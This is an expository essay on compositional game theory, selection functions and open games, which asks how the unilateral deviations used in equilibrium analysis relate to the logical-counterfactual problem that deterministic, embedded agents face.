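# Unilateral deviations in compositional game theory and the impossible alternatives of deterministic agents

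## The question and the basic concepts

Compositional game theory is a method for building large games out of smaller ones, with exact rules for how they fit together. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues developed it in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), partly in the hope of analysing economic models too large for the standard tools. Like all game theory, it depends on comparisons with moves that nobody makes. To find out whether a player has chosen well, the theorist puts a different move into a payoff function and sees what the player would have got.

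The same question is much harder for a computer program that is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose the program can prove from its own source code that it will cooperate, and it has to work out what it would get by defecting. The assumption that it defects contradicts a theorem, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so "it would get everything" and "it would get nothing" both follow. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists this among the open problems of decision theory as the problem of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a provably false statement were true. Does the game theorist's answer carry over to the program?

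### Games and equilibrium

The simplest games have players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff function that takes one move from every player and returns a number for each player. A strategy is a complete plan of play. If everyone moves at once, a strategy is a move. For a player who moves later and sees what happened before, a strategy is a function from what they have seen to a move. A strategy profile lists one strategy per player.

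The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players cooperates (C) or defects (D) without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A unilateral deviation is a change of one player's strategy while every other player's strategy stays as it is. Write σ for a profile and σ[i ↦ x] for the same profile with player i switched to x. If q is the payoff function and qᵢ its i-th number, then player i faces the function

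kᵢ(x) = qᵢ(σ[i ↦ x]),

which assigns to each possible deviation the payoff it would bring. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium when no player's function takes a higher value anywhere than at the strategy that player already has.

At mutual defection, Row's function sends D to 1 and C to 0, so Row has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither has Column. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Row's function there sends C to 2 and D to 3. The two profiles with a single cooperator are not equilibria either, since the cooperator gets 0 and would get 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

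The check on mutual defection used the two zeros in the table, which are payoffs for combinations of moves that don't occur when both players defect. Game theorists accept this because whoever defines the game specifies payoffs for all four combinations, regardless of which one will be played. Ghani and colleagues keep this step and generalise only the next one. Instead of requiring players to choose the largest payoff, they allow any selection function, a rule that takes a function from moves to results and returns the acceptable moves.

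### Deterministic agents

A deterministic agent is one whose program and input together fix its action. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask in what sense a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment could have taken other actions, given that it will select exactly one. They also ask how to construct the situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something that it doesn't do. They use the payoff table above, with two identical deterministic programs as the players.

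Demski and Garrabrant explain the change of viewpoint with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he can look for the input with the best output. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and the action she ends up taking is one more fact about that environment. The usual recipe for choice, "find the action that maximises f", requires a function f, and Emmy doesn't have one. The row player in the table is in Alexei's position, as is anyone who writes down a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this person has already done most of the work by dividing the world into an agent and a remainder in which different agents can be placed.

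An action can be fixed without being known. Soares and Fallenstein note that a reasoner can have a program's source code and all the laws of logic and still not know what the program outputs, because working it out takes time. Determinism alone does not interfere with an agent's deliberation. Problems arise when the agent can prove things about its own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, an agent free to take a ten-dollar bill may take the five because of a valid proof.

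### Three ways for an alternative not to happen

"Suppose the agent had defected" can describe three quite different departures from the facts.

The supposition may be *merely false*, as when the agent cooperated but nothing in the description of the situation ruled out defection. Every unplayed cell of a payoff table represents a supposition of this kind.

It may be *contrary to law*. Given the machine's past state and the laws of physics, its circuits were bound to produce "cooperate", so defection would need either a different past or a breach of the laws. Philosophers call a supposition counterlegal if it is physically impossible in itself, such as something travelling faster than light. The machine's defection is a milder case, because it is impossible only given the machine's history.

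The alternative may instead be *contradictory*. Suppose the agent's program A returns C on the input it actually receives. Then "A returns D on this input" is false in the way "7 is even" is false, and no change to the past or to physics would make it true.

The usual theory of "what if" fails for contradictory suppositions. On the standard account, "if P were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in all the closest possible worlds where P holds. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true whatever Q is. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* surveys the dispute over this result. Some philosophers accept it and explain away the appearance that such conditionals differ in truth value. Others add impossible worlds to the theory, and must then explain which of them are closer than others. Kocurek sets aside counterlegals, which suppose a violation of the laws of nature,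 because they don't raise the same puzzle.

Whether a supposition is possible or impossible depends on what we hold fixed. Kocurek relays an example in which a student writes a program to search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and to print "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false, although the printing is possible, since the computer might malfunction. We take the sentence to assume that the code runs properly, and on that reading the printing is impossible if Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent. "The agent defects" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can describe what a piece of hardware does or what a given program returns.

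The approaches to an agent's alternatives divide along these lines:

- Ordinary and compositional game theory deal with merely false alternatives.
- Conditioning, which treats the action as a piece of evidence and updates on it, also needs an alternative that the model leaves open, with a probability above zero.
- Causal intervention takes on alternatives contrary to law. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define an intervention as the assignment of new mechanisms to some of a model's variables, so a local breach of the old mechanism is exactly what the method represents.
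- Varying the program exchanges a contradictory supposition for a merely false one. That this program returns D may be absurd, but somebody could have submitted a different program.
- Only the search for a theory of logical counterfactuals meets the contradictory supposition head-on. Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of this kind in 2014, and Demski and Garrabrant still counted it as an open problem five years later.

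### String diagrams

These approaches are hard to compare partly because of their notation. In *Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) observe that probability theorists write "P" for almost everything and leave the reader to infer the underlying model. They trace several well-known paradoxes to readers assuming different models. String diagrams make more of the model explicit. In these drawings, a box stands for a process and a wire for something that passes between processes, such as a number, a message or a move.

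There are two ways of joining boxes:

```
in sequence:    A ──[ f ]── B ──[ g ]── C

in parallel:    A ──[ f ]── B
                D ──[ h ]── E
```

Joining two processes in sequence, written f ; g, feeds the output of f into g, so the output type of f must match the input type of g. Joining them in parallel, written f ⊗ h, places them side by side, with no restriction on their types. A bare wire is the process that does nothing, and wires may cross. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players are boxes in parallel, and each outputs a move that feeds into a shared payoff box.

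What makes these drawings a calculus is a short list of equations. The most useful is the interchange law,

(f ⊗ h) ; (g ⊗ k) = (f ; g) ⊗ (h ; k).

Placing boxes side by side in each stage and then running the stages in sequence gives the same process as connecting the boxes along each line in sequence and then placing the lines side by side. Together with the other rules, this lets one slide boxes along wires and straighten tangles without changing the process. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, give the slogan "only the connectivity matters", with the caveat that the attachment points on a box have an order, so swapping a box's two inputs generally yields a different process. A box with no input wires is called a state, and a diagram with no loose wires is called closed.

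They also give an example of what string diagrams add to ordinary formulas. The expression f(g(x), g(x), y) can mean either duplicating x and running g twice, or running g once and duplicating the answer. A string diagram distinguishes these two procedures, which differ for random processes.

### Copying, discarding and determinism

Informally, a Markov category is a collection of processes that one can join in sequence and in parallel, together with operations for copying and discarding any value. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019) gives the definition in common use. The definition requires that copying a value and discarding one of the copies is the same as doing nothing, that the order of the copies does not matter, and that running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

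The example to keep in mind has finite sets as wires. A box f from X to Y is a table of probabilities f(y | x), with the entries for each x adding up to 1. Sequential joining sums over the intermediate value,

(f ; g)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x),

and parallel joining multiplies probabilities, since the two processes run independently. (Di Lavore and colleagues keep the name "Markov category" for those that can also split every joint distribution into a marginal and a conditional. For Fritz this is an optional further axiom, and the finite example satisfies it.)

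In any Markov category, a process is deterministic when running it once and copying the result equals copying the input and running it twice:

```
             ┌── Y               ┌──[ f ]── Y
X ──[ f ]────●         =    X ───●
             └── Y               └──[ f ]── Y
```

A coin toss fails the test because one toss, copied, gives two heads or two tails with probability 1/2 each, whereas two tosses give each of the four combinations with probability 1/4. For the general finite case, suppose f yields y on input x with probability p. Running f once and copying the result produces the pair (y, y) with probability p, while running it twice produces that pair with probability p². These probabilities are equal only if p is 0 or 1, so the deterministic boxes are exactly the ordinary functions. Fritz also proves that joining deterministic boxes in sequence or in parallel gives a deterministic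 box.

Determinism is a property of a single box, whereas whether an agent's action is settled depends on the whole diagram, with every input supplied. An agent that cooperates on reading 0 and defects on reading 1 has a deterministic box, but it has no particular action until its input is supplied. If a fair coin supplies the input, the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Conversely, a box that randomises on input 1 but always cooperates on input 0 is not deterministic, but its action is settled in any diagram that feeds it a 0. Discarding every wire except the action wire leaves a state, and the action is settled when that state is what Lorenz and Tull call sharp, meaning that all the probability is on one value. If every box in the diagram is deterministic, including the sources, then every wire is settled, and getting a different action requires changing a box.

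This reading requires the action wire to stay loose. Discarding it too would close the diagram completely, and in a Markov category every closed diagram equals the empty one, which is just the probability 1 and doesn't record what the agent did. Closed diagrams in compositional game theory keep much more information. Ghani and colleagues write the prisoner's dilemma as a game with no loose wires, and it still includes all four strategy profiles and a relation that marks mutual defection as the best response to each of them.

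## Selection functions: alternative moves as inputs to a function

If a diner always orders the second most expensive wine, anyone who has seen the list, including the diner himself, can prove which bottle he will order. The list still shows the price of every other bottle, and anyone can read a bottle's price without supposing that he orders it.

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses the diner as an example of an agent who does not maximise. The example also illustrates how compositional game theorists treat alternatives in general. They evaluate a function at the alternative move without assuming that the player makes it.

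### The type of a selection function

Let X be the set of moves open to a player and R the set of possible results, which can be payoffs, prices, election winners or anything else. A function k : X → R, called the player's context in this literature, assigns a result to each move. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning that its moves do not depend on chance. According to the paper, such an agent's context defines the outcome that follows each of its choices, and the agent needs to know nothing else about its situation. The assumption does not reduce generality, because R may itself consist of probability distributions.

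A multi-valued selection function has the type

δ : (X → R) → P(X),

where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. The standard example, for numerical results, is

argmax(k) = {x ∈ X | k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ ∈ X}.

The output is a set because several moves may tie for the maximum. For the diner, k is the price list and δ(k) contains the bottles with the second highest price, so his choice depends on the prices of bottles he doesn't order. If three bottles cost 20, 30 and 40, he orders the one at 30. If the restaurant cuts the price of the most expensive bottle from 40 to 25, he switches to it, although the price of his usual bottle has not changed.

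A selection function has to give an answer for every function from X to R, including functions that never arise in the game being modelled. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, calls this a key distinguishing feature of compositional models. It lets a modeller describe a player once and reuse that description in a different game. Hedges (2016), in *Towards compositional game theory*, explains the idea in terms of programming. The player computes a move, and the continuation k is the computation that the environment then performs on that move.

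### From the outcome function to one player's function

In a game with n players who move simultaneously, the outcome function q takes one move from each player and returns a result in R. At a profile σ, player i's context is the function from the definition of Nash equilibrium:

kᵢ(x) = q(σ[i ↦ x]).

Its value is the whole outcome instead of player i's own payoff. The selection function δᵢ determines which part of the outcome matters to player i. In an ordinary game, R consists of lists of n payoffs, and δᵢ maximises the i-th payoff.

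Hedges describes the gain as reducing a game-theoretic problem to a decision-theoretic one, since kᵢ already includes the other players' behaviour. Putting x in the i-th place of σ replaces σᵢ, so kᵢ depends on the other players' strategies and not on σᵢ. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row therefore faces the same function at (C, C) as at (D, C).

The best-response relation B holds between a profile σ and a profile σ′ when

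σ′ᵢ ∈ δᵢ(kᵢ) for every player i,

with each kᵢ computed from σ. So σ describes what the others do, and σ′ lists a strategy that each player would find acceptable in reply. A selection equilibrium is a profile that stands in this relation to itself. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, prove that for maximising players the selection equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. The proof is short. The condition σᵢ ∈ argmax(kᵢ) means that no x gives player i more than σᵢ does, and kᵢ(σᵢ) is just q(σ), because putting a player's own strategy back into the profile changes nothing.

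Here are the definitions applied to the prisoner's dilemma, showing only each player's own payoff:

| Profile σ | Row's function | Column's function | Best response σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | C ↦ 2, D ↦ 3 | C ↦ 2, D ↦ 3 | (D, D) |
| (C, D) | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | C ↦ 2, D ↦ 3 | (D, D) |
| (D, C) | C ↦ 2, D ↦ 3 | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | (D, D) |
| (D, D) | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1 | (D, D) |

There are sixteen ordered pairs of profiles, and B contains the four in the table. Only (D, D) appears as its own best response, so mutual defection is the only selection equilibrium. Some games, such as matching pennies, have none. In that game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so in every profile the losing player would win by turning their coin over.

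Ghani condenses the construction into the equation Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax. For two selection functions s and t, and an outcome function q with one component for each player, the pair (x, y) belongs to (s ⊗ t)(q) when

x ∈ s(q₁(–, y)) and y ∈ t(q₂(x, –)).

The dash marks where the player's alternatives are substituted. Equilibrium then results from placing two maximisers side by side, without a separate principle of rationality. The product s ⊗ t is also a selection function, whose moves are pairs, but it does not maximise. In the prisoner's dilemma it selects (D, D), although both players prefer (C, C).

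### Deviations when the moves come in order

Suppose now that Column sees Row's move before replying. Column's strategy might be "copy whatever Row did". If Row deviates, should Column's reply stay the same or change in response to the new move?

Ghani and colleagues answer with the unilateral deviation operator Uᵢ. It takes a move x for player i and a profile σ, and returns the complete sequence of moves m that results:

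mᵢ = x, and mⱼ = σⱼ(m₁, …, mⱼ₋₁) for every other player j.

Players who move before player i make the same moves they would have made anyway. Player i makes the move x, whatever σᵢ prescribes. Everyone after player i applies their unchanged strategy to a history that contains x. Player i's context is then kᵢ(x) = q(Uᵢ(x, σ)).

If Column copies Row's move, Row gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so Row should cooperate. In Column's context, however, Row's move is already fixed. If Row has cooperated, Column gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so copying is not a best response and the profile is not an equilibrium. Checking Row's two moves against Column's four possible strategies leaves one equilibrium, in which Row defects and Column would defect after either move.

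In a sequential game, a unilateral deviation holds the other players' *strategies* fixed, but their moves may change. It can affect later moves but not earlier ones. Its payoff can also depend on replies that are never made. In the equilibrium just described, Row would get 0 from cooperating because Column would reply by defecting, but Row doesn't cooperate, so Column never makes that reply.

Ghani and colleagues' equilibrium condition tests only the move that a strategy produces in actual play, so it doesn't check whether such a reply would be good. They note that their definition is weaker than subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires good replies after every possible history. Column's unused reply also passes the stricter test in this example, but in other games the value of an alternative may depend on a threat that the threatening player would be foolish to carry out.

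### Players who try to predict the outcome

Selection functions are more interesting for the problem of self-reference when moves and results are the same kind of thing (X = R). A player can then aim for a fixed point of k, a move x with x = k(x).

Hedges and colleagues work through an example in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, based on Keynes's comparison of investors to people judging a beauty contest. Three judges vote simultaneously for contestant A or contestant B, and the majority decides. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 don't care who wins, but each wants to have voted for the winner. Their selection function is

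fix(k) = {x ∈ X | x = k(x)}, or all of X if no such x exists.

The second clause makes a judge indifferent when no vote could turn out right. Judge 3's position in three of the eight profiles, with the votes listed in order, is as follows:

| Votes | Winner | Judge 3's function | Acceptable votes | Is Judge 3 content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | A ↦ A, B ↦ A | A | yes |
| AAB | A | A ↦ A, B ↦ A | A | no |
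| ABB | B | A ↦ A, B ↦ B | A or B | yes |

The selection equilibria are AAA, ABB, BAA and BBB, the profiles in which Judges 2 and 3 agree. Judge 1 cannot change the result in any of them and so has no reason to switch.

The profile AAB shows why the theory selects moves rather than results. A wins however Judge 3 votes, but only a vote for A is a vote for the winner. If all three judges want to vote for the winner, a test based only on results accepts all eight profiles, while selection equilibrium accepts only the two unanimous ones.

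A modeller can get the same equilibria from ordinary payoffs by working out the winner for every profile and giving each judge a 1 if their vote matches it and a 0 if not. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges and colleagues say they were tempted to call the fixed-point players "reflexive agents", because these players do inside the model what the modeller otherwise does outside it. *The algebra of predicting agents* (Bolt, Hedges and Winschel, 2018) studies such players in general, as agents whose goal is to predict a future value correctly.

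This resembles self-prediction. The forecast helps to bring about the result, so the agent needs a forecast that remains true once it has been made. A program reasoning about its own output faces a similar circularity. But the equation x = k(x) compares a move with a result, and the function k connecting them comes from outside the agent. If the result is simply the agent's own move, then k(x) = x for every x, and the equation gives no guidance because every forecast is correct and every move is acceptable. This happens to Judge 3 at ABB, where the other two votes cancel out and the winner is whoever Judge 3 votes for.

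After the vote, we need to know the values of k at moves a predicting agent didn't make only if its forecast was wrong. If Judge 3 voted A and A won, the vote was acceptable, whatever would have followed a vote for B. A maximiser's move, by contrast, is acceptable only in comparison with the alternatives. Now suppose k(A) = B, so that a vote for A would be wrong. If k(B) = B, then B is the only acceptable vote. If k(B) = A, which would happen if the minority's candidate won and the other two judges split, no vote can be right and the second clause of the definition makes both votes acceptable.

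Bolt and colleagues drop the second clause, so their agent accepts nothing when k has no fixed point. The agent still has to find a correct forecast before it moves, and each forecast it rejects is a claim about what would have happened. They say that an equilibrium depends on the players' reasoning about strategies they don't play. They also tried treating two games as equivalent whenever the games behave alike in every equilibrium, but replacing the parts of a larger game with equivalent parts could give a whole that was not equivalent to the original. So a theory that builds games from parts must also describe how those parts behave outside equilibrium.

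### What the type assumes

The type (X → R) → P(X) contains assumptions about the agent's alternatives. The most basic is that k is total, meaning that it has exactly one value at every move in X. (Hedges uses "total" differently, for a selection function that never returns the empty set.) If k(D) is missing, or has two candidate values and nothing to decide between them, then k is not a function from {C, D} to R and argmax has no input. For example, an agent that derives both "defecting yields 0" and "defecting yields 100" from a contradiction has not found a value for k(D).

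The values need not be exact. Ghani considers a player who maximises some function k′ that differs from k by at most e at each move. If x is the best move according to k′, then for any other move x′

k(x) ≥ k′(x) − e ≥ k′(x′) − e ≥ k(x′) − 2e,

so the player loses at most 2e by relying on k′. When Column cooperates, Row's payoffs are 2 and 3, and Row still defects as long as both estimates are off by less than one half. But the guarantee requires a bound on the error at every move, including the ones the player rejects. If Row put the payoff from defecting at −10, Row would cooperate, receive the expected 2 and see nothing that revealed the mistake.

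The type also requires k to be complete before any move is selected, because a selection function takes k as input and returns moves. The players' dependence on one another doesn't change this order, because the equilibrium test starts from a full strategy profile, computes each player's k from it, and only then checks whether each strategy is acceptable.

Finally, the value of k at an unchosen move is the same whichever move the player chooses. Against a cooperating Column, defection is worth 3 to Row whether Row cooperates or defects. This follows from the rule σ[i ↦ x], which changes player i's move to x and leaves the other players' moves the same. The selection function would accept any function of the right type, so someone who thinks that the other players' choices vary with Row's can keep argmax but has to supply a different k.

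### The payoff function as part of the problem

The best justification for assuming a function like this is that it is part of the statement of the problem. Hedges says that the outcome function, together with its type, "completely specifies the rules" of a simultaneous game. Without the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, the description of the prisoner's dilemma is incomplete, and there is no fact yet about what Row should do.

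On this view, the entries of the table describe a player's position, not the character of whoever occupies it. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges and colleagues assign the outcome function to the situation and the selection functions to the players, so that they can change either one while keeping the other fixed. When they replace judges who care who wins with judges who want to vote for the winner, they keep the majority rule. If the result of a vote for B depended on whether the judge was the sort of person to vote for B, they could not compare the two sets of judges in the same contest.

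The separation also removes the apparent contradiction. If Row's selection function δ returns {C} for every k, we can prove that Row never defects. It is also true that k(D) = 3 if Column cooperates. These statements are consistent because the first is about δ and the second is about k. A contradiction would arise only if we added the premise that D belongs to δ(k), which we don't need to evaluate k at D.

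Some researchers who worry most about agents inside their environments, including Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, have also found it useful to start from an agent's options. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from the assumption that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions. It develops a calculus for how such sets change with the level of description and how they combine when agents act together. This is a reasonable way to study what follows from having options, but it does not explain how a deterministic program comes to have them.

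The defence therefore works for a game theorist testing a profile, who starts with a problem already divided into moves and results. It does not help an agent like Emmy, whom Demski and Garrabrant place inside her environment without a function from moves to results.

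## Open games: how a deviation travels through a composed game

In the examples so far, the modeller could read each player's payoff function off a table. In a larger game, working out that function can take most of the effort. The amount a firm would earn from a lower price may depend on a rival's response, which may in turn depend on what the rival's suppliers do next. Ghani describes this as a limit of selection functions, because when one game follows another, the earlier game's payoff function has to come from outside the model. Open games compute it from the later games.

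### The parts of an open game

An open game has four wires, two running forwards and two running backwards:

```
          ┌───────┐
   X ────▶│       │────▶ Y
          │   G   │
   S ◀────│       │◀──── R
          └───────┘
```

X is now the set of things the players can observe before they move, and Y is the set of moves. R contains the results that come back from whatever happens later, and S contains what the game passes back to whatever happened earlier. Ghani and colleagues define an open game on these wires by four parts:

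- a set Σ of strategy profiles
- a play function, play : Σ × X → Y, which turns a profile and an observation into a move
- a coplay function, coplay : Σ × X × R → S, which turns a profile, an observation and a result into a value for earlier games
- a best-response function B, which takes a context and returns a relation on Σ.

A context is a pair (x, k). The state x records what has happened, and the function k : Y → R gives the result that would follow each move. G receives only k from the later players and stages, however many there are.

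Ghani and colleagues illustrate coplay, the least familiar part of an open game, with someone who gives a friend money to buy champagne. The friend decides what to do at the shop and gets a bottle, and his coplay function describes what he hands back. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, in *Bayesian open games*, describe this backward step as counterfactual because it carries payoffs into the past. Play and coplay form what computer scientists call a lens, a pair of functions in which one runs forwards and the other backwards.

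The smallest open game that involves a choice is a decision. One player observes x and picks a move, so a strategy σ is a function from X to Y. Coplay returns nothing of interest. In the context (x, k), the strategy σ′ is a best response to σ when

σ′(x) ∈ argmax(k).

The old strategy σ doesn't appear in this condition, because a decision has no other players. Any selection function can replace argmax. The remaining basic pieces are strategically trivial, with only one strategy, which they accept in every context. They copy values, compute payoffs and return them to the players. Alternatives are therefore compared only in the decisions.

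### Joining two games in sequence

Suppose H follows G, so that H observes the moves of G and passes its results back to G. A profile of the composite game is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. In the context (x, k), the profile (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) when both of these hold:

- σ′ is a best response to σ in G, in the context (x, k′)
- τ′ is a best response to τ in H, in the context (play_G(σ, x), k).

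The function k′ is

k′(y) = coplay_H(τ, y, k(play_H(τ, y))).

The value of k′ at a move y comes from running H on the observation y with the strategy τ, applying k to the result, and passing that value back through H's coplay function. Since y can be any move, not only the one σ makes, k′ also assigns a number to each deviation in G. As before, the players in H keep their strategy τ, but their moves may change with y.

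The rule gives G a function that covers all its possible moves, but gives H only the state that σ actually produces.

Games played in parallel follow the rule for simultaneous moves from the previous section. Ghani and colleagues show that decisions joined in these two ways have the same best-response relations as the textbook simultaneous and sequential games. Composition produces the unilateral deviation operator from the previous section, so the operator no longer needs a separate definition.

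### A market entry game

*Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) models two firms deciding whether to enter the same new market. Firm 1 decides first, and Firm 2 sees that decision before making its own. If both enter, each loses 10. A firm that enters alone gains 5, and a firm that stays out gets 0.

Let G be Firm 1's decision and H be Firm 2's. Since the payoffs depend on both moves, H outputs Firm 1's move y together with the reply τ(y), and its coplay function sends the payoffs back unchanged. The formula for k′ then reduces to

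k′(y) = k(y, τ(y)).

For each of Firm 2's four strategies, the table gives Firm 1's payoffs under k′ and then tests Firm 2's reply to Firm 1's best move.

| Firm 2's strategy | Firm 1 enters | Firm 1 stays out | Firm 1's best move | Firm 2's reply to it | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter | −10 | 0 | stay out | enters: 5 instead of 0 | yes |
| Copy Firm 1 | −10 | 0 | stay out | stays out: 0 instead of 5 | no |
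| Do the opposite | 5 | 0 | enter | stays out: 0 instead of −10 | yes |
| Never enter | 5 | 0 | enter | stays out: 0 instead of −10 | yes |

The equilibrium in which Firm 1 stays out rests on a threat. Firm 2's strategy is "always enter", so if Firm 1 entered, Firm 2 would too, and each would get −10. Firm 2 would do better to stay out in that case, but the rule holds Firm 2's strategy fixed when computing k′, so Firm 1 compares 0 from staying out with −10 from entering. The rule tests Firm 2's strategy only at the state reached, where Firm 1 has stayed out, so it never tests the threat.

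Firm 2's strategy "never enter" contains a different mistake, which is also never reached in play. Firm 1 enters and Firm 2 rightly stays out, but if Firm 1 had stayed out, Firm 2 would have stayed out too and missed a gain of 5.

### Nash and subgame perfect equilibrium

Subgame perfect equilibrium requires good replies after every possible history. The market entry game has only one such equilibrium, in which Firm 1 enters and Firm 2 does the opposite of whatever Firm 1 does.

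The composition rule yields Nash equilibria because it tests H at one state. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter rule, which tests H at every state that some strategy of G could produce. The paper also defines an operator that turns H into a game A → H, whose players choose a strategy of H for each element of a set A. A strategy f of this larger game is acceptable only if f(a) is acceptable in H for every a in A. Taking A to be Firm 1's possible moves removes both faulty equilibria. Even with mixed strategies, which let the firms randomise, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which Firm 1 certainly enters and Firm 2 certainly does the opposite.

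*Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) keeps the original composition rule and uses maps between open games to recover both Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. Maps out of the trivial game, which has no players, can pick out either kind of equilibrium.

Under subgame perfection, more unrealised situations need an interpretation than under Nash equilibrium. If Firm 1 is a deterministic program, one of its two moves never occurs. For Nash equilibrium, Firm 2's reply to that move only has to be listed, so that k′ has a value there. Subgame perfection also requires the reply to be a good one, which calls for an account of what Firm 2 should do on observing a move that Firm 1's program rules out.

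The 2017 paper extends this reasoning to games that repeat forever, where a deviation in the first round travels through infinitely many later rounds. To find the deviation's value, one runs the rest of the strategy profile on a history that begins with the deviating move, then applies the payoff function to the whole infinite sequence. The remaining strategy must also be acceptable in the game that follows each possible first move.

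### Errors and chance

An error in the payoffs travels back along the same path as the payoffs. Ghani considers only coplay functions that never enlarge the difference between two results. If the modeller's k is then wrong by at most e at every outcome, k′ is also wrong by at most e at every move. When Firm 2 plays "always enter", Firm 1 chooses between −10 and 0, and its better choice stays the same as long as e is below 5. No similar bound covers a mistake about Firm 2's strategy. If Firm 2 would actually stay out after an entry, the value of entering jumps from −10 to 5, even though every payoff in the model is correct.

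Chance causes a more basic difficulty. The coplay function of the composite game is

coplay_G(σ, x, coplay_H(τ, play_G(σ, x), q)),

where q is the result that comes back to H. This expression contains play_G(σ, x), which the forward run has already computed once. If G tossed a coin, the forward run might give heads and the backward run tails, and H would then pass back a result for a move that G hadn't made. The original definition therefore works only if G is deterministic in the sense given earlier for boxes.

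In the Bayesian version, Bolt and colleagues replace the play function with a process that outputs a move and a record of the run. The backward step uses this record instead of running the game again. The context grows to include a set of hidden states, a joint distribution over hidden states and observations, and a function from hidden states and moves to distributions over results. This allows random strategies and private information, but a deviation is still a different input to a function that the rest of the model provides.

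### Separating the arena from the players

A game with no unconnected wires consists only of a set of profiles and a best-response relation. Ghani and colleagues count two open games as equal if their profiles match one to one and everything else agrees. They point out the strange consequence that the prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one person picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount. Both games have four profiles, one of which is the best response to every profile. Ghani and colleagues regard this as a technical effect of their equivalence relation, which a richer category would avoid. Still, the example shows that the definition contains little information about who is playing.

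Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, introduce players explicitly. An open game with agency has two components. Its arena consists of play and coplay functions, with strategies entering as a separate input and rewards leaving as a separate output:

play : Ω × X → Y,

coplay : Ω × X × R → W × S.

Here Ω is the set of strategy profiles and W is the set of rewards. The other component is a selection function, which takes a function from Ω to W as its input. A state x and a payoff function k close the two sides of the arena and turn it into a function of this type. The equilibria are the strategy profiles that the selection function returns.

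Arenas combine much more freely than preferences do. Two people's separate goals don't determine what they would choose if they chose together. Capucci and colleagues therefore build the whole arena first and attach a selection function to each player at the end, using the product of selection functions from the previous section.

They also show that how decisions are grouped into players can change the equilibria. In one of their examples, three players each choose L or R, and (L, L, L) is an equilibrium with payoffs 1, 3 and 1. If one person makes both the first and the third decision, the same moves are no longer an equilibrium, because that person gains by changing both to R. The first and third players in the original game always receive the same payoff, so both would gain from the double change, but neither can make it alone.

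What counts as a unilateral deviation thus depends on which decisions the modeller assigns to one player when connecting the players to the arena. The connection can also copy one strategy to two places, which matters later for agents with copies. Capucci and colleagues prove that, with the right connections, the equilibria of the open game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game tree it represents. This holds even if a player can't tell which of several points in the tree has been reached.

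### Capucci's criticism

In film and literary studies, "diegetic" describes what exists inside the world of a story, such as dialogue but not a voice-over. Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, argues that the players' reasoning in an open game with agency resembles a voice-over. One profile enters the arena, one outcome follows, and one reward for each player comes back. Nothing in this process compares the profile with any alternative. To find the equilibria, the analyst turns the arena into a function and passes it to a selection function outside this process.

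Capucci considers this a serious conceptual flaw. In a more general framework that Capucci had helped to develop, an agent is a system attached to the arena. Open games with agency have only a set of strategies in that position, so by this standard they contain no agents. A neural network in training meets the standard better because its diagram includes the component that adjusts the parameters. In *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, a talk on the same work, Capucci (2022) distinguishes the model dynamics that modellers specify, which turn inputs into outcomes, from the counterfactual dynamics that players need, which describe how the outcome would change if something else changed.

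### Sending whole payoff functions backwards

In Capucci's repair, each backward wire carries a function u : Y → V, which gives the payoffs for every move in Y. Here V is the set of payoff lists, with one number per player. Before the repair, the wire carried only a single result, for the move actually made.

With this change, the modeller no longer has to specify coplay separately. If a stage of the game applies a function f : X → Y and receives u from later stages, it sends back the function that takes x to u(f(x)).

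When the stage also involves a strategy, the resulting function depends on both the strategy and the state. The player at this stage needs a function of the strategy alone, while earlier stages need a function of the state alone. Capucci calls the map that makes this split the Nashator:

n(x̄, ȳ, u) = ( u(–, ȳ), u(x̄, –) ).

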